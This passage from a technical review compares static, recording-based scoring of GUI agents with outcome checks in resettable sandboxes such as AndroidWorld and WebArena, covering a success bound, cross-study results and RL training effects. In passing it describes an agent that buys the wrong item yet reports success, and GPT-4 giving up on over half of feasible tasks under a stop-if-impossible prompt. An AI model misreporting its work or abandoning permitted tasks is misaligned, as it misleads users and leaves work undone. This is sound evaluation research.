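Single-path scoring lowers scores by rejecting valid actions. But static tests can also make an agent look better than it is, because it continues from the demonstrator's work after every step. Its errors don't accumulate, and it never has to notice or repair one.

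Suppose an agent matches the demonstrator on 90% of steps and makes a mistake on the other 10%, so η is zero. Its step success rate on the static test is 90%, regardless of whether it can recover from mistakes. On a working shop, recovery affects how often it completes a task with eight necessary steps. If every mistake is fatal, it completes 0.9⁸, or about 43%, of tasks. If it has steps to spare, it completes 0.95⁸, or about 66%, when it repairs half of its mistakes, and 0.98⁸, or about 85%, when it repairs four out of five.

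A mistake can also make later steps harder. An agent that opens a red kettle's page by accident has to continue from that page, with the wrong click in its history. If it doesn't notice the mistake, it may add the red kettle to the basket and report success.

These effects apply mainly to the step success rate, which can greatly overstate an agent's ability. An agent that gets 90% of recorded steps right may complete well under half of its tasks. The static task success rate usually understates ability, because many attempts that would succeed on the working site would not match the recording throughout. An agent that does match every recorded action would normally see the same screens on the working site and reach the same result, though this can fail if the labels are wrong, the matching rule is too loose, the site has changed or a pop-up appears that the recording left out.

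*UItron* (2025) reports that the same model consistently scored higher in interactive tests than in static ones. The paper's explanation is that an agent can explore and recover in an interactive environment, whereas a single failed step in a static test fails the whole task. Interactive tests also give credit for valid routes that the demonstrator didn't take, so recovery may account for only part of the difference.

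*OpenCUA* describes a static score as a measure of how often the agent's first choice is right. Its researchers expect static and interactive scores to correlate when the interactive test allows few steps, because the agent then has little opportunity to undo a mistake. With a generous step limit, an agent that makes mediocre first choices but routinely checks its work could outscore one that is usually right at first but never checks.

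Giving an agent a history of correct actions can affect rankings too. *Mobile-Bench-v2* (2025) compared two frameworks for building phone agents, AppAgent-v1 and MobileAgent-v2. AppAgent-v1 did better in a single-path test that supplied the correct earlier actions, while MobileAgent-v2 did better in a test that allowed several paths and made each agent continue from its own earlier choices. The researchers attribute the reversal to the supplied history, because it lets an agent concentrate on the current page. They say an agent that depends on its own decisions is more likely to get stuck on a wrong path.

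Scores were still consistently higher in the test that allowed several paths. The freedom to take another route seems to have raised these agents' scores more than their earlier mistakes lowered them. Agents that take the usual route but rarely notice their errors could score lower in that test. The two tests differed in both the paths they allowed and the history they supplied, so either difference could explain the reversal between the frameworks.

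### A bound on live success

In *GUI-Libra*, Yang and colleagues combine both distortions in one inequality. They start by defining a partially verifiable reward. Let *s* be the agent's state, which includes the instruction and the history as well as the screen. Let *A*\*(*s*) be the set of valid actions in that state, and let *ã*(*s*) be the demonstrated action, which they assume belongs to the set. The static test gives an action *a* the mark

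*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = *ã*(*s*), and 0 otherwise.

The reward is partially verifiable if a mark of 1 guarantees that the action is valid but a mark of 0 doesn't guarantee that it is invalid.

Yang and colleagues then prove a lower limit on the agent's success when its actions take effect:

*J* ≥ 1 − *H* · *C* · (1 − *M* − η).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *J* is the probability that the agent completes the task.
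- *H* is the maximum number of steps in an attempt.
- *M* is the static step score, which is the chance of matching the demonstrated action, averaged over the recorded states.
- η is the chance of taking a valid action that doesn't match, averaged over the same states.
- *C* measures how different the agent's own states are from the recorded ones. For each recorded state and each step of an attempt, divide the probability that the live agent is in that state by the state's share of the recordings. *C* is the largest of these ratios.

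To prove this, Yang and colleagues assume that a failed attempt contains at least one invalid action, so the chance of failure is at most the chance of at least one invalid action. That chance is at most the sum of the chances at each of the *H* steps. On the recorded states, the average chance of an invalid action is 1 − *M* − η. The live agent may encounter difficult states more often than they appear in the recordings, but no state is more than *C* times as common for the agent as it is in the recordings. The chance of an invalid action at any one step is therefore at most *C* · (1 − *M* − η). Adding this up over *H* steps gives an upper limit of *H* · *C* · (1 − *M* − η) on the chance of failure, and subtracting that from 1 gives the lower limit on the chance of success.

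With *C* = 1 and eight steps, agent A's guaranteed success rate is 1 − 8 × 0.05 = 0.6, or 60%, fairly close to its true rate of 66% under independence. For B the formula gives 1 − 8 × 0.20 = −0.6, which provides no information because a probability can't be negative. In general, the guarantee is useful only if the chance of a valid action exceeds 1 − 1/(*H* · *C*), which is 87.5% in this example.

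A's guarantee also depends on knowing that η is 0.35, which can't be learned from a static test. Someone with only the static scores would have to allow for η being zero. The formula would then give −2.2 for A and −1 for B, so neither would have a useful guarantee.

Yang and colleagues add an example in which the static score and the true success rate move in opposite directions. The task is a single choice among three actions. One is valid and demonstrated, another is valid but not demonstrated, and the third is invalid and causes failure.

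| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the demonstrated action (*M*) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chooses the other valid action (η) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Chooses the invalid action | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| True success (*J*) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The static score doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while true success falls from 0.9 to 0.5. With one step and one state, *H* and *C* are both 1, and the bound is exact for both agents. The static score misleads only because it doesn't measure η. If the two columns showed the same agent before and after training, the developer would see the score double and might release the worse version.

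The difficulty disappears when a task has one step and one valid action, such as clicking a button named in the instruction. Then η is zero and the bound becomes *J* ≥ 1 − *C* · (1 − *M*). If the test screens are also typical of those the agent will encounter, the static score equals the success rate.

### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem needs a small change before *C* can be set to 1 for A and B. Yang and colleagues define *C* by comparing the agent's states at one step with the recorded states from all steps together. Every agent starts an eight-step task on the first screen, but if each step has its own screen, the first screen makes up only an eighth of the recorded states. The ratio at the first step is therefore 8, so *C* is at least 8 for any agent, including one that copies the demonstrator perfectly. With *C* at 8, A's guarantee falls from 0.6 to −2.2. Comparing the agent's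 states at each step with the recorded states at the same step solves the problem. If all recordings have the same length, the proof still works, and *C* can equal 1.

It is harder to defend the assumption that the agent never reaches a state missing from the recordings. An agent that searches for "kettle" instead of "blue kettle" sees a list that the demonstrator never saw. Even tapping the magnifying glass instead of pressing Enter creates a new state, because the state includes the history of actions. So with one recording per task, any departure from the demonstrator before the last step breaks the assumption. η is meant to measure these departures, but the theorem, read literally, covers only agents that rarely make them before the last step, and for those agents η is close to zero at every earlier step.

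Agent A rarely meets this condition. It matches all of the first seven steps in only about 3% of its attempts (0.6⁷). In the other 97%, it leaves the recorded states before the end, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Ignoring the history and treating two states as the same if their screens look alike would partly help. In the *CoCo-Agent* sample, this would cover the 25 acceptable departures that led to a screen similar to the demonstrator's next one, but not the other 39.

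A static test provides no evidence about how an agent performs on unrecorded screens. Suppose agent A's actions are valid 95% of the time on recorded screens but 80% of the time elsewhere. If it takes another valid route at the first step and never rejoins the recorded one, its chance of getting through the remaining seven steps is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. If its actions were valid 95% of the time on unrecorded screens too, that chance would be 0.95⁷, or about 70%, but the static results could be the same.

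The assumption that every failure includes an invalid action is more reasonable, but it depends on the step limit. With a limit of four steps, an agent on one of the five-action routes to the blue kettle would fail after four valid actions. A higher limit avoids this but weakens the bound. Doubling *H* from 8 to 16 lowers A's bound from 0.6 to 0.2. The bound is too pessimistic for agents that correct their mistakes, because it treats every invalid action as fatal.

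The proof also assumes that every recorded action is valid, but Yang and colleagues themselves found label errors in AndroidControl. In the random sample that the *AMEX* reviewers checked, about 6.6% of labels were wrong. An agent that copied all those labels would have *M* = 1. With *C* = 1, the bound would guarantee success, even though about one in every 15 of the agent's actions would be wrong.

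Yang and colleagues use the theorem to argue that training should keep an agent close to a reference model that has learned from demonstrations. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two models choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ. Suppose the divergence is at most ε in every state, and the reference model chooses something other than the demonstrated action with average probability δ. Then

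η ≤ δ + √(ε/2).

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, η can't exceed 0.2. This limits how much η can change during training, so an increase in the static score is more likely to reflect a real improvement. But the agent has less freedom to choose valid actions that the demonstrator didn't take.

They also derive a limit on *C*, but it is much weaker. Relative to the reference model, *C* can grow by as much as *H* · √(2ε)/ρ, where ρ is the rarest state's share of the recordings. For eight steps, ε = 0.02 and 10,000 equally common states, this is 8 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 16,000. If *C* is anywhere near that large, the bound on success is useless unless the agent almost never makes a mistake. The argument therefore supports staying close to the reference model during training, but it doesn't turn a static score into a numerical guarantee.

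## What happened when agents were scored both ways

Some researchers have scored the same agents both against a recording and on working software. Their results show how far apart the two scores can be and whether the two methods rank the agents in the same order.

### SeeAct on recorded and live websites

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, compared four agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks, 30 from each of the benchmark's test groups. The first was FLAN-T5-XL, a small language model trained on Mind2Web's demonstrations. The second was GPT-4, which read the text of the page and had no such training. The third was the researchers' own agent, SeeAct, which used GPT-4V to look at a screenshot, describe the next action in words, and then pick the element it meant from a list, a step called grounding. In the fourth, GPT-4V described the action and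 a person did the grounding.

The agents took the usual static test and then worked on live websites. A person watched each live attempt, prevented harmful actions such as placing an order, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Agent | Recording, every step matched | Recording, one mismatch allowed | Live websites |
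|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 4.4% (4) | 24.4% (22) | 8.9% (8) |
| GPT-4 | 1.1% (1) | 12.2% (11) | 13.3% (12) |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | 3.3% (3) | 12.2% (11) | 37.8% (34) |
| SeeAct with human grounding | 13.3% (12) | 27.8% (25) | 51.1% (46) |

All four agents did better on live websites than on the strict static test, but by very different amounts. The fine-tuned model completed twice as many tasks and SeeAct about 11 times as many.

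A developer relying on the step scores would have chosen the wrong agent. Over the full test groups, the fine-tuned model matched more steps than SeeAct on new tasks (53.5% to 40.2%), on new websites (41.1% to 32.4%) and in new subject areas (38.9% to 36.8%). On live websites, however, SeeAct completed more than four times as many tasks. The fine-tuned model had probably learned the demonstrators' habits, which help little on a live site.

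The column that allows one mismatch supports this explanation. The fine-tuned model had at most one mismatch on 22 tasks but completed only eight live, so probably either many of its mismatches were real mistakes or it did worse once it had to continue from its own actions. SeeAct had at most one mismatch on 11 tasks but completed 34 live. If the tasks were the same in both tests, at least 23 of its live successes were on tasks where it had two or more mismatches with the recording.

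However, some tasks differed between the static and live tests, because Zheng and colleagues updated the dates in tasks such as booking flights and replaced tasks that no longer worked after a website changed. Two of the leads could also be chance. The fine-tuned model beat SeeAct by one task on the strict static test, and GPT-4 beat the fine-tuned model by four tasks on the live test. SeeAct's live lead over the fine-tuned model is much less likely to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is roughly 28% to 48%, compared with 5% to 17% for the fine-tuned model.

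Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference between static and live scores to tasks with several workable plans. This probably explains much of it, but a live website also lets an agent correct its mistakes. In one example, GPT-4V identified a phone number in the wrong format and proposed fixing it. The experiment has no condition that allows other plans but forbids corrections, so it can't separate the two contributions.

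In live tests, having a person do the grounding also helped more on longer tasks, because a wrong click on a live site affects every later step. Static tests don't measure this harm from bad grounding.

### Human review of phone attempts

The human check in Android in the Wild comes closer to isolating the effect of valid routes other than the recorded one. Rawles and colleagues had people watch an agent work and mark an attempt as failed if any action was incorrect, even if the agent then repaired the mistake. People still passed more attempts than counted as successful under the complete score. Valid actions missing from the recording can explain this difference, but recovery can't, because attempts with repaired mistakes failed the human check too.

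The agent was a model trained to copy the demonstrations, and it received the current screen along with the two previous screens and actions. People checked an average of 86.5 attempts from each of four test groups, all involving Google apps. On the Google apps tasks in these groups, the agent's average partial score was 75.7% for a random sample of ordinary tasks, 63.4% for tasks on an unfamiliar version of Android, 48.4% for instructions about unfamiliar subjects, and 57.4% for instructions with unfamiliar verbs.

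The share of attempts that people judged successful tended to rise and fall with the partial score, while the complete score was lower than both. Rawles and colleagues conclude that the partial score reliably approximates success, especially for short tasks, and that the complete score is a lower bound. However, the complete score only tends to be a lower bound, because the matching rule can also pass wrong actions, such as a swipe in the opposite direction.

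In this check of one agent on four groups of tasks, the groups with lower partial scores were generally harder for it in practice too. This doesn't show that static scores can be used to compare agents, because the check didn't test whether a second agent with a higher partial score would complete more tasks. The agent had also learned from the same collection of demonstrations, so it probably took unrecorded routes less often than an agent that hadn't. With about 87 attempts per group, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

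### Step accuracy and success on AndroidWorld

More recently, Yang and colleagues tested 17 agents on 398 recorded steps from AndroidControl-v2, their corrected version of AndroidControl, and on AndroidWorld. In AndroidWorld, agents use real apps on emulated phones, and a program checks whether the phone ends in the right state. The researchers ran 115 of its 116 tasks, because one wouldn't start, and allowed 20 steps for each.

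The table shows nine of the agents, with static scores for high-level instructions. The researchers trained the GUI-Libra agents themselves, starting from Alibaba's Qwen models. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The GPT models worked with UGround, a separate model that turns a description of a button into a position on the screen.

| Agent | Recorded steps matched | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
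|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-8B | 64.3% | 42.6% |
| GUI-Libra-4B | 62.3% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 with UGround | 61.3% | 48.7% |
| GUI-Libra-7B | 59.3% | 29.6% |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 57.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5-mini with UGround | 52.8% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36.4% | 3.5% |

GUI-Libra-3B matched 228 steps on the static test, and GPT-4o matched 227. On AndroidWorld, GPT-4o completed 49 tasks and GUI-Libra-3B completed 29, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

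Trouble carrying out individual steps doesn't seem to explain why GUI-Libra-3B scores lower than GPT-4o on AndroidWorld. With low-level instructions, GUI-Libra-3B matched 85.9% of the recorded steps and GPT-4o matched 78.4%. GPT-4o may more often take valid routes that the demonstrator didn't, or it may cope better with unfamiliar screens and its own mistakes. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

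GUI-Libra-8B leads GPT-5 on the static test and trails it on AndroidWorld, but this reversal is less certain. The static gap is 12 steps out of 398 and the AndroidWorld gap is seven tasks out of 115, so either could disappear with another sample of tasks.

GUI-Libra-8B's lead on a static web benchmark also disappeared on live websites. On corrected Multimodal-Mind2Web recordings, it matched the recorded action on 50.5% of steps, compared with 40.1% for GPT-4.1 with UGround. Both agents also attempted Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, and two language models judged the attempts. One judge scored both agents at 36.7%, and the other scored GPT-4.1 with UGround at 22.7% and GUI-Libra-8B at 19.3%.

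Across all 17 agents, the correlation between step accuracy on AndroidControl-v2 and success on AndroidWorld is about 0.84, where 1 means the scores fall exactly on a rising line. Much of this correlation comes from agents that do badly on both tests. Among the nine agents with step accuracy above 56%, it is about 0.57. The static test is therefore much more useful for separating weak agents from strong ones than for choosing among the strong ones.

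Static scores gave a better indication of whether training had improved a model. All four GUI-Libra agents beat the Qwen models they started from on both tests. The 3B model gained 20.9 points on recorded steps and 21.7 on AndroidWorld, and the 8B model gained 9.5 and 12.2. But while the 7B and 4B models had almost equal static gains, of 12.8 and 13.0 points, the 7B model gained 21.8 on AndroidWorld and the 4B model gained 15.6.

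### Differences in software and training data

Some of the disagreement between static and interactive scores may come from the scaffold, the software around the model. The GPT models had a second model to locate buttons, while each GUI-Libra agent did everything itself. A scaffold can also help with long tasks by keeping notes. When Yang and colleagues added a module that summarised each step, without changing the models themselves, Qwen3-VL-4B's success on AndroidWorld rose from 27.0% to 36.5%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 30.4% to 39.1%.

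Other papers report very different AndroidWorld scores for the same models. *UI-Mem* (2026) lists Qwen3-VL-4B at 45.3%. In *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured 32.8% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which scored 16.5% in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues report 7.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) list that model twice, at 22.0% and, with their own prompt, at 14.9%.

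Scores in Yang and colleagues' tests were probably low partly because an attempt counts as a success only if the phone ends in the right state and the agent announces that it is done. An agent that completes the task but keeps tapping until its 20 steps run out fails. Whatever the causes, these differences between static and interactive scores are as large as many of the differences between models. Comparing a static score from one paper with an interactive score from another can therefore make the papers seem to disagree when they don't, or hide a real disagreement.

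Static scores depend on software too. *Bel* (2026), which presents a way to improve an agent's choices without training, describes faults in a scoring script written for an earlier agent, GUI-R1. The script leaves out steps where the correct action has neither a target nor an argument, such as going back, waiting or stopping. It also ignores the name of the action, so a step falsely passes if the agent declares the task finished but gives a point close to the recorded click.

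The same script can make a model look worse than it is. It could not extract an action from 17% to 43% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers, depending on the test set, mostly because the model had copied part of the prompt or used the wrong kind of quotation marks. It failed on only one answer from the two GUI-R1 agents combined. Some of an agent's lead over its base model on static benchmarks may therefore reflect better formatting rather than better decisions.

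Another difference is that the GUI-Libra agents learned from recordings in several collections, including AndroidControl and Multimodal-Mind2Web, the sources of the two static tests. Their training had therefore exposed them to the demonstrators' habits and the kinds of labels used in the tests. To build the corrected test, Yang and colleagues began with 500 AndroidControl steps and used Qwen3-VL-32B to remove those on which the recorded action didn't fit the low-level instruction, leaving 398. This may have favoured agents from the Qwen family if the filter kept steps that Qwen models interpret easily.

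### Correlations in other studies

Qu and colleagues compared static step scores with AndroidWorld success for six models. The static scores accounted for 48% of the variation in success (*R*² = 0.48), and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.66. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking matched fewer recorded steps than Qwen2.5-VL-3B (54.5% versus 56.7%) but completed far more AndroidWorld tasks (52.0% versus 13.0%).

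The first of these models writes out its reasoning before acting, which static tests seem to undervalue. Qu and colleagues found that several models matched more recorded steps when they answered without reasoning. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 3B model at an intermediate stage of training. Turning off its reasoning raised its score on recorded web steps from 32.0% to 37.1% but lowered its success on AndroidWorld from 13.0% to 8.7%. A developer who looked only at the web recordings would have turned the reasoning off. However, the web and phone tests cover different software, and the model's score on high-level phone recordings also fell slightly, from 44.5% to 42.7%.

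Lu and colleagues also found weak relationships between static and interactive scores. Scores on AndroidControl with high-level instructions accounted for 47% of the variation in AndroidWorld success, and scores on GUI Odyssey, another collection of phone recordings, accounted for 40%. The correlation of 0.84 across Yang and colleagues' 17 agents corresponds to about 70%. In all of these studies, agents with better static scores tended to have better interactive ones, but static scores left much of the variation in interactive scores unexplained.

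Both groups of researchers changed the history that the agent sees and got scores that followed AndroidWorld success more closely. Qu and colleagues used the agent's own history where possible, and the resulting step score followed success more closely than the ordinary step score. Lu and colleagues let the agent continue with its own history and stopped the test at the first mismatch. They report that this score accounted for 93% of the variation in AndroidWorld success.

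That figure seems to depend on the choice of models. The main results in *UI-S1* include 11 entries with both an AndroidWorld score and an own-history score, which measures the average share of each task completed. Across these entries, a straight line accounts for only about 60% of the variation. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and the 7B version had similar own-history scores, 17.8% and 17.4%, but scored 31.5% and 22.0% on AndroidWorld. Using an agent's own history removes one artificial feature of a static test, but the test still stops an agent that takes a valid route other than the recorded one. *OpenCUA* reports a clear positive correlation for a static test that accepts any of several actions at each step.

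### Training agents on recorded answers

Single-path scoring can also change how an agent behaves if a developer uses the score as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task repeatedly, and training makes attempts like its higher-scoring ones more likely.

Yang and colleagues have the model give eight answers to the same recorded screen, and reward those that match the demonstrator's action. The training method, GRPO, then compares each answer with the rest of the group:

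*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ,

where *r* is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely.

Suppose the agent gives eight answers for the shop's home page. In five it searches for "blue kettle", as the demonstrator did, and in three it opens the category menu. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each search gets an *A* of about +0.77 and each menu choice gets −1.29. After enough rounds of training, the agent stops using the menu. Its static score on this step rises from 62.5% towards 100%, but it is no better at buying kettles, and it may do worse when the search box is broken.

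To limit this effect, Yang and colleagues use KL regularisation, which penalises drift from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The training objective is the reward term minus β times the KL divergence between the current model and the starting one, with β set to 0.005 for the 7B model and 0.001 for the others. The penalty discourages any large change in the model's preferences, whether the affected route is a valid alternative or a mistake, so a route that the starting model often took is less likely to disappear.

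Many developers leave this penalty out when they train models on mathematics, where a program can check the answer regardless of how the model reached it. When Yang and colleagues trained computer-use agents with and without the penalty, the training reward rose in almost the same way. But without it, the agents' choices became much less varied, and their scores on both AndroidControl and AndroidWorld eventually fell while the training reward kept rising.

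The researchers also saved copies of the 3B and 7B models during training and scored each copy on both the static and interactive tests. The correlation between the two scores was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. This fits their theorem, in which a static score is more informative when an agent stays close to the demonstrations.

The difference between 0.89 and 0.63 could have arisen by chance, because the reported significance levels imply only about 14 copies in each group. Successive copies from one training run are also similar, so they provide less evidence than 14 separate agents would. Combining two model sizes may raise both correlations, because the larger model could be better at both tests. Even the higher correlation comes from versions of agents trained in the same way, so it doesn't show that a static test can rank agents from different developers.

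The penalty had a modest effect on final performance. The 3B model completed 21.7% of AndroidWorld tasks without it and 25.2% with β at 0.001, a difference of four tasks. With β at 0.05, success fell to 20.0%, probably because the stronger penalty kept the model from changing enough to improve.

A control experiment supports the idea that the problem comes from steps with several valid answers. Yang and colleagues trained models only to click on a described element, a task with one step and normally one correct target. Performance rose, levelled off and did not later decline. Scores on two separate clicking tests had a correlation of about 0.98 even with no penalty. Both tests were static, so the result shows that the training was stable, but not whether the models would succeed on longer tasks.

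### Reducing the penalty for a mismatch

Yang and colleagues also weaken the negative signals directly. They multiply each negative *A* by

λ = min(λ₀ + κ*p*, 1),

where *p* is the share of the eight answers that match the recording, and λ₀ and κ are settings that the developer chooses. Positive values stay the same. The reasoning is that when a model rarely chooses the recorded action, its other choices may well be valid, whereas when it nearly always chooses that action, an exception is more likely to be a mistake.

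For the 4B model, λ₀ is 0.5 and κ is 1.5. If one of eight answers is to search for "blue kettle" and the other seven are to open the category menu, *p* is 0.125 and λ is about 0.69. Each menu choice then gets −0.26 instead of −0.38. The search still gets +2.65, so training still moves the model towards the demonstrator's route but penalizes the menu choices less.

With this adjustment, the 4B model's success rate rose from 39.1% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld and from 22.2% to 24.4% on WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of tasks on locally hosted websites. The AndroidWorld gain is only four tasks. Yang and colleagues also warn that the method is sensitive to its settings, and the settings they chose for the other models vary widely. For the 7B model, λ₀ is 1.4 and κ is −0.5, so λ falls below 1 only when seven of the eight answers match, and then only to 0.96. These settings reverse the original reasoning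 and change almost nothing, so the 7B model's results provide little evidence for the method.

Lu and colleagues improved results much more by changing the history during training. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which completed 14.9% of AndroidWorld tasks with their prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning on recordings, which gave the model the demonstrator's history, raised this to only 15.7%. On 150 interactive web tasks drawn from Android in the Wild, it lowered success from 28.8% to 19.8%.

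In the paper's own method, the agent keeps its earlier actions and reasoning in the history. When it departs from the recording, the program inserts the demonstrator's action and carries on. Each action also earns credit for the matches that follow it, so a choice that leads to a run of correct steps counts for more. This raised success to 30.4% on AndroidWorld and 36.3% on the web tasks. Only one action per step still counted as correct, so single-path scoring can't have been the only problem with the ordinary method. Its supplied history, or its failure to reward an action for what came after it, must have contributed too.

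Chen and colleagues scored actions without matching them to a recording. They collected 52,000 examples of agents' actions on phone screens, and people judged whether each action helped to complete the task. A model trained on these judgements scored new actions, so it could reward opening the category menu even if no demonstrator had done so. When they used this model to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B on working phones, the agent's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 32.8% to 40.5%, compared with 37.0% for training that rewarded only the final outcome. They didn't test a reward for matching a recording, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from crediting unrecorded routes.

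More accurate labels led to more completed tasks. Experts checked a sample of 100 actions and found that the human labels were 98% accurate, while GPT-4o's were 86% accurate with a basic prompt. Chen and colleagues trained one scoring model on each set of labels and used it to choose among the agent's proposed actions. The agent's success rate on AndroidWorld was 36.2% with the human labels and 33.6% with GPT-4o's, a gap of about three tasks.

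## Checking the outcome in a resettable environment: WebArena, AndroidWorld and OSWorld

Most of the studies above measured what an agent can really do by its success on AndroidWorld. AndroidWorld runs each attempt in a sandbox, a self-contained copy of websites, apps or a computer that researchers can reset to the same starting state. The agent's actions take effect there, so researchers can check the outcome and give credit for any valid route. Counting successes in a sandbox estimates *J*, the chance of completing the task, without needing to know η, the chance of a valid action that differs from the demonstrator's.

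### An outcome check for the kettle

For the kettle task, the set-up and the check could look like this:

```
before the attempt:
    restore the shop from its saved copy
    log in as a customer whose basket is empty

after the attempt:
    candidates = products that are kettles, blue and in stock
    lowest     = the lowest price among the candidates
    basket     = the customer's basket, read from the shop's database

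    if the basket does not hold exactly one item:  return FAIL
    if the item is not one of the candidates:      return FAIL
    if the item costs more than lowest:            return FAIL
    return PASS
```

Three agents might attempt the task as follows:

| Route | Actions | Basket at the end | All steps match the recording? | Outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search "blue kettle", sort by price, open the first result, add it | 4 | Cheapest blue kettle | Yes | Pass |
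| Choose "Kettles" in the menu, filter by blue, read down the list, open the cheapest, add it | 4 | Cheapest blue kettle | No | Pass |
| Search "kettle", open a red one, add it, open the basket, remove it, search "blue kettle", sort by price, open the first result, add it | 9 | Cheapest blue kettle | No | Pass |

The program reaches its last line in all three cases. The agent on the second route never sorted the list, and the agent on the third made a mistake and corrected it, but neither is visible in the basket. The check compares prices instead of requiring a specific product, so it also accepts either of two equally cheap kettles.

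Restoring the shop between runs matters as much as checking the outcome. Suppose the task is to put one kettle in the basket. If the first agent's kettle were still there, a second agent that added one would end up with two and fail, while an agent that did nothing would pass.

### WebArena's websites and tasks

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to whole websites in *WebArena*. They went through about 200 examples from their own browser histories and chose the four kinds of site that stood out: an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing computer code, and the management pages behind an online shop. They ran open-source software for each and filled it with data from real sites. The shop has about 90,000 products, and the forum has 127,390 posts from 95 Reddit communities. Agents can also use a map, a calculator, a notepad, a copy of English Wikipedia and some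 user manuals.

By running their own sites, the researchers avoided CAPTCHAs and unannounced changes. They could also give each user a history. The agent uses the shop as a customer who has placed more than 35 orders in two years, so a task can require the agent to find out when this customer last bought shampoo.

Each site comes as a Docker image, a package containing everything the site needs to run, including its software and database. To reset a site, a researcher deletes the running copy and starts a new one from the image, which takes a few seconds to a minute. Many tasks only involve looking something up, so they leave the site unchanged and don't require a reset.

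The researchers made WebArena's 812 tasks by filling in blanks in 241 templates, such as "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one". Tasks from the same template can differ a lot in difficulty. Copying one project on the code site is simple, but copying every project that belongs to Facebook means repeating the same operation many times.

### How WebArena marks an attempt

Some tasks ask for an answer, and others ask the agent to reach a page or change something on a site. Zhou and colleagues check them in different ways:

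| Check | Example task | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Name the customer with the most cancellations | "Samantha Jones" and nothing else |
| Required phrases | Find the name and email address that go with a phone number | Any answer containing both |
| Model-based match | Compare the walking and driving times between two places | An answer that GPT-4 considers equivalent to 2 hours 58 minutes on foot and 21 minutes by car |
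| Page address | Open the code changes waiting for the user's review | The address of the correct page |
| Page content | Ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York | A newest post in the "nyc" forum that contains "a car in NYC" |

An exact match suits answers with only one sensible form. If the expected answer is "Samantha Jones", it rejects "The customer is Samantha Jones", so the task has to make the expected format clear. Checking only that the answer contains certain phrases allows for different wording, but an agent could pass by listing ten customers, as long as the right one is among them.

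For the model-based match, GPT-4 uses the question and the reference answer to label the agent's answer correct, partially correct or incorrect. Only "correct" earns credit. This method covers 82 tasks, and in 49 of them the answer is a date or a length of time, so GPT-4 only has to recognise that, say, "2h58min" and "2:58" mean the same. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 900 dates and 900 durations in various formats, and GPT-4 judged all of them correctly. Its labels also matched the researchers' on 39 of 40 examples that they checked by hand.

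A program with two parts checks tasks that change a website. The first part, the locator, fetches the relevant content by querying the site's database, calling the site's programming interface or running a script on a page. The second part looks for the expected text in that content. For the question about cars, the locator finds the newest post and reads its address and body, so the agent can reach the forum through a menu, a search or a typed address. However, a post asking "Do I need a car in New York City?" would fail because it lacks the required phrase.

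WebArena also includes tasks that can't be done, such as finding a telephone number that the shop doesn't publish, and the correct response to these is "N/A". The published percentages imply that there are 36 such tasks.

The best agent in the original experiments used GPT-4 and completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, each from a different template. About half of the students' failures came from misreading the task, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the work unfinished.

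GPT-4 got its best score after the researchers removed a sentence telling it to stop if a task seemed impossible. With that sentence, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and scored 11.70% overall. By the published percentages, 28 of its 95 successes were on impossible tasks. Without the sentence, it succeeded on 117 tasks, 16 of them impossible. An outcome score can therefore hide a large change in behaviour, because an agent earns credit for declining impossible tasks as well as for completing feasible ones.

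### One AndroidWorld task from set-up to clean-up

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is a phone sandbox with 116 tasks in 20 apps. Every attempt runs on an emulated Pixel 6 with Android 13, and the clock always starts at 15:34 on 15 October 2023, so "this Friday" is the same date each time. The researchers fixed the version of each app and chose only apps that need no login and keep their data on the phone, where a program can read it.

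Each of the 116 tasks is a template, and a program fills in its blanks with random values. The program derives these values from a number called a seed, so two agents tested with the same seed get identical tasks. Changing the seed produces new ones.

One template is "Send a text message using Simple SMS Messenger to {number} with message: {message}". The program generates a phone number and a message, puts them into the instruction, and clears the phone's text message database. The agent receives the instruction and the current screen. It might open the app, tap the button for a new conversation, enter the number, type the message and press send. Then it reports that it has finished.

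The check searches the database where Android stores text messages, and the attempt passes if it contains a message with the right number and the right words. An agent that mistyped the number, deleted it and tried again leaves the same record as one that typed it correctly the first time. A clean-up program then empties the database so that nothing carries over to the next task.

Other checks look for a file, a row in an app's database or a phone setting. Where these are impractical, the checking program reads the screen, for example to see whether the clock app's timer shows the requested time. Some set-up programs also add distractions, such as extra calendar events that should stay when the task is to delete certain others. When a task combines two jobs, such as writing a note and texting it to someone, each job earns half the credit.

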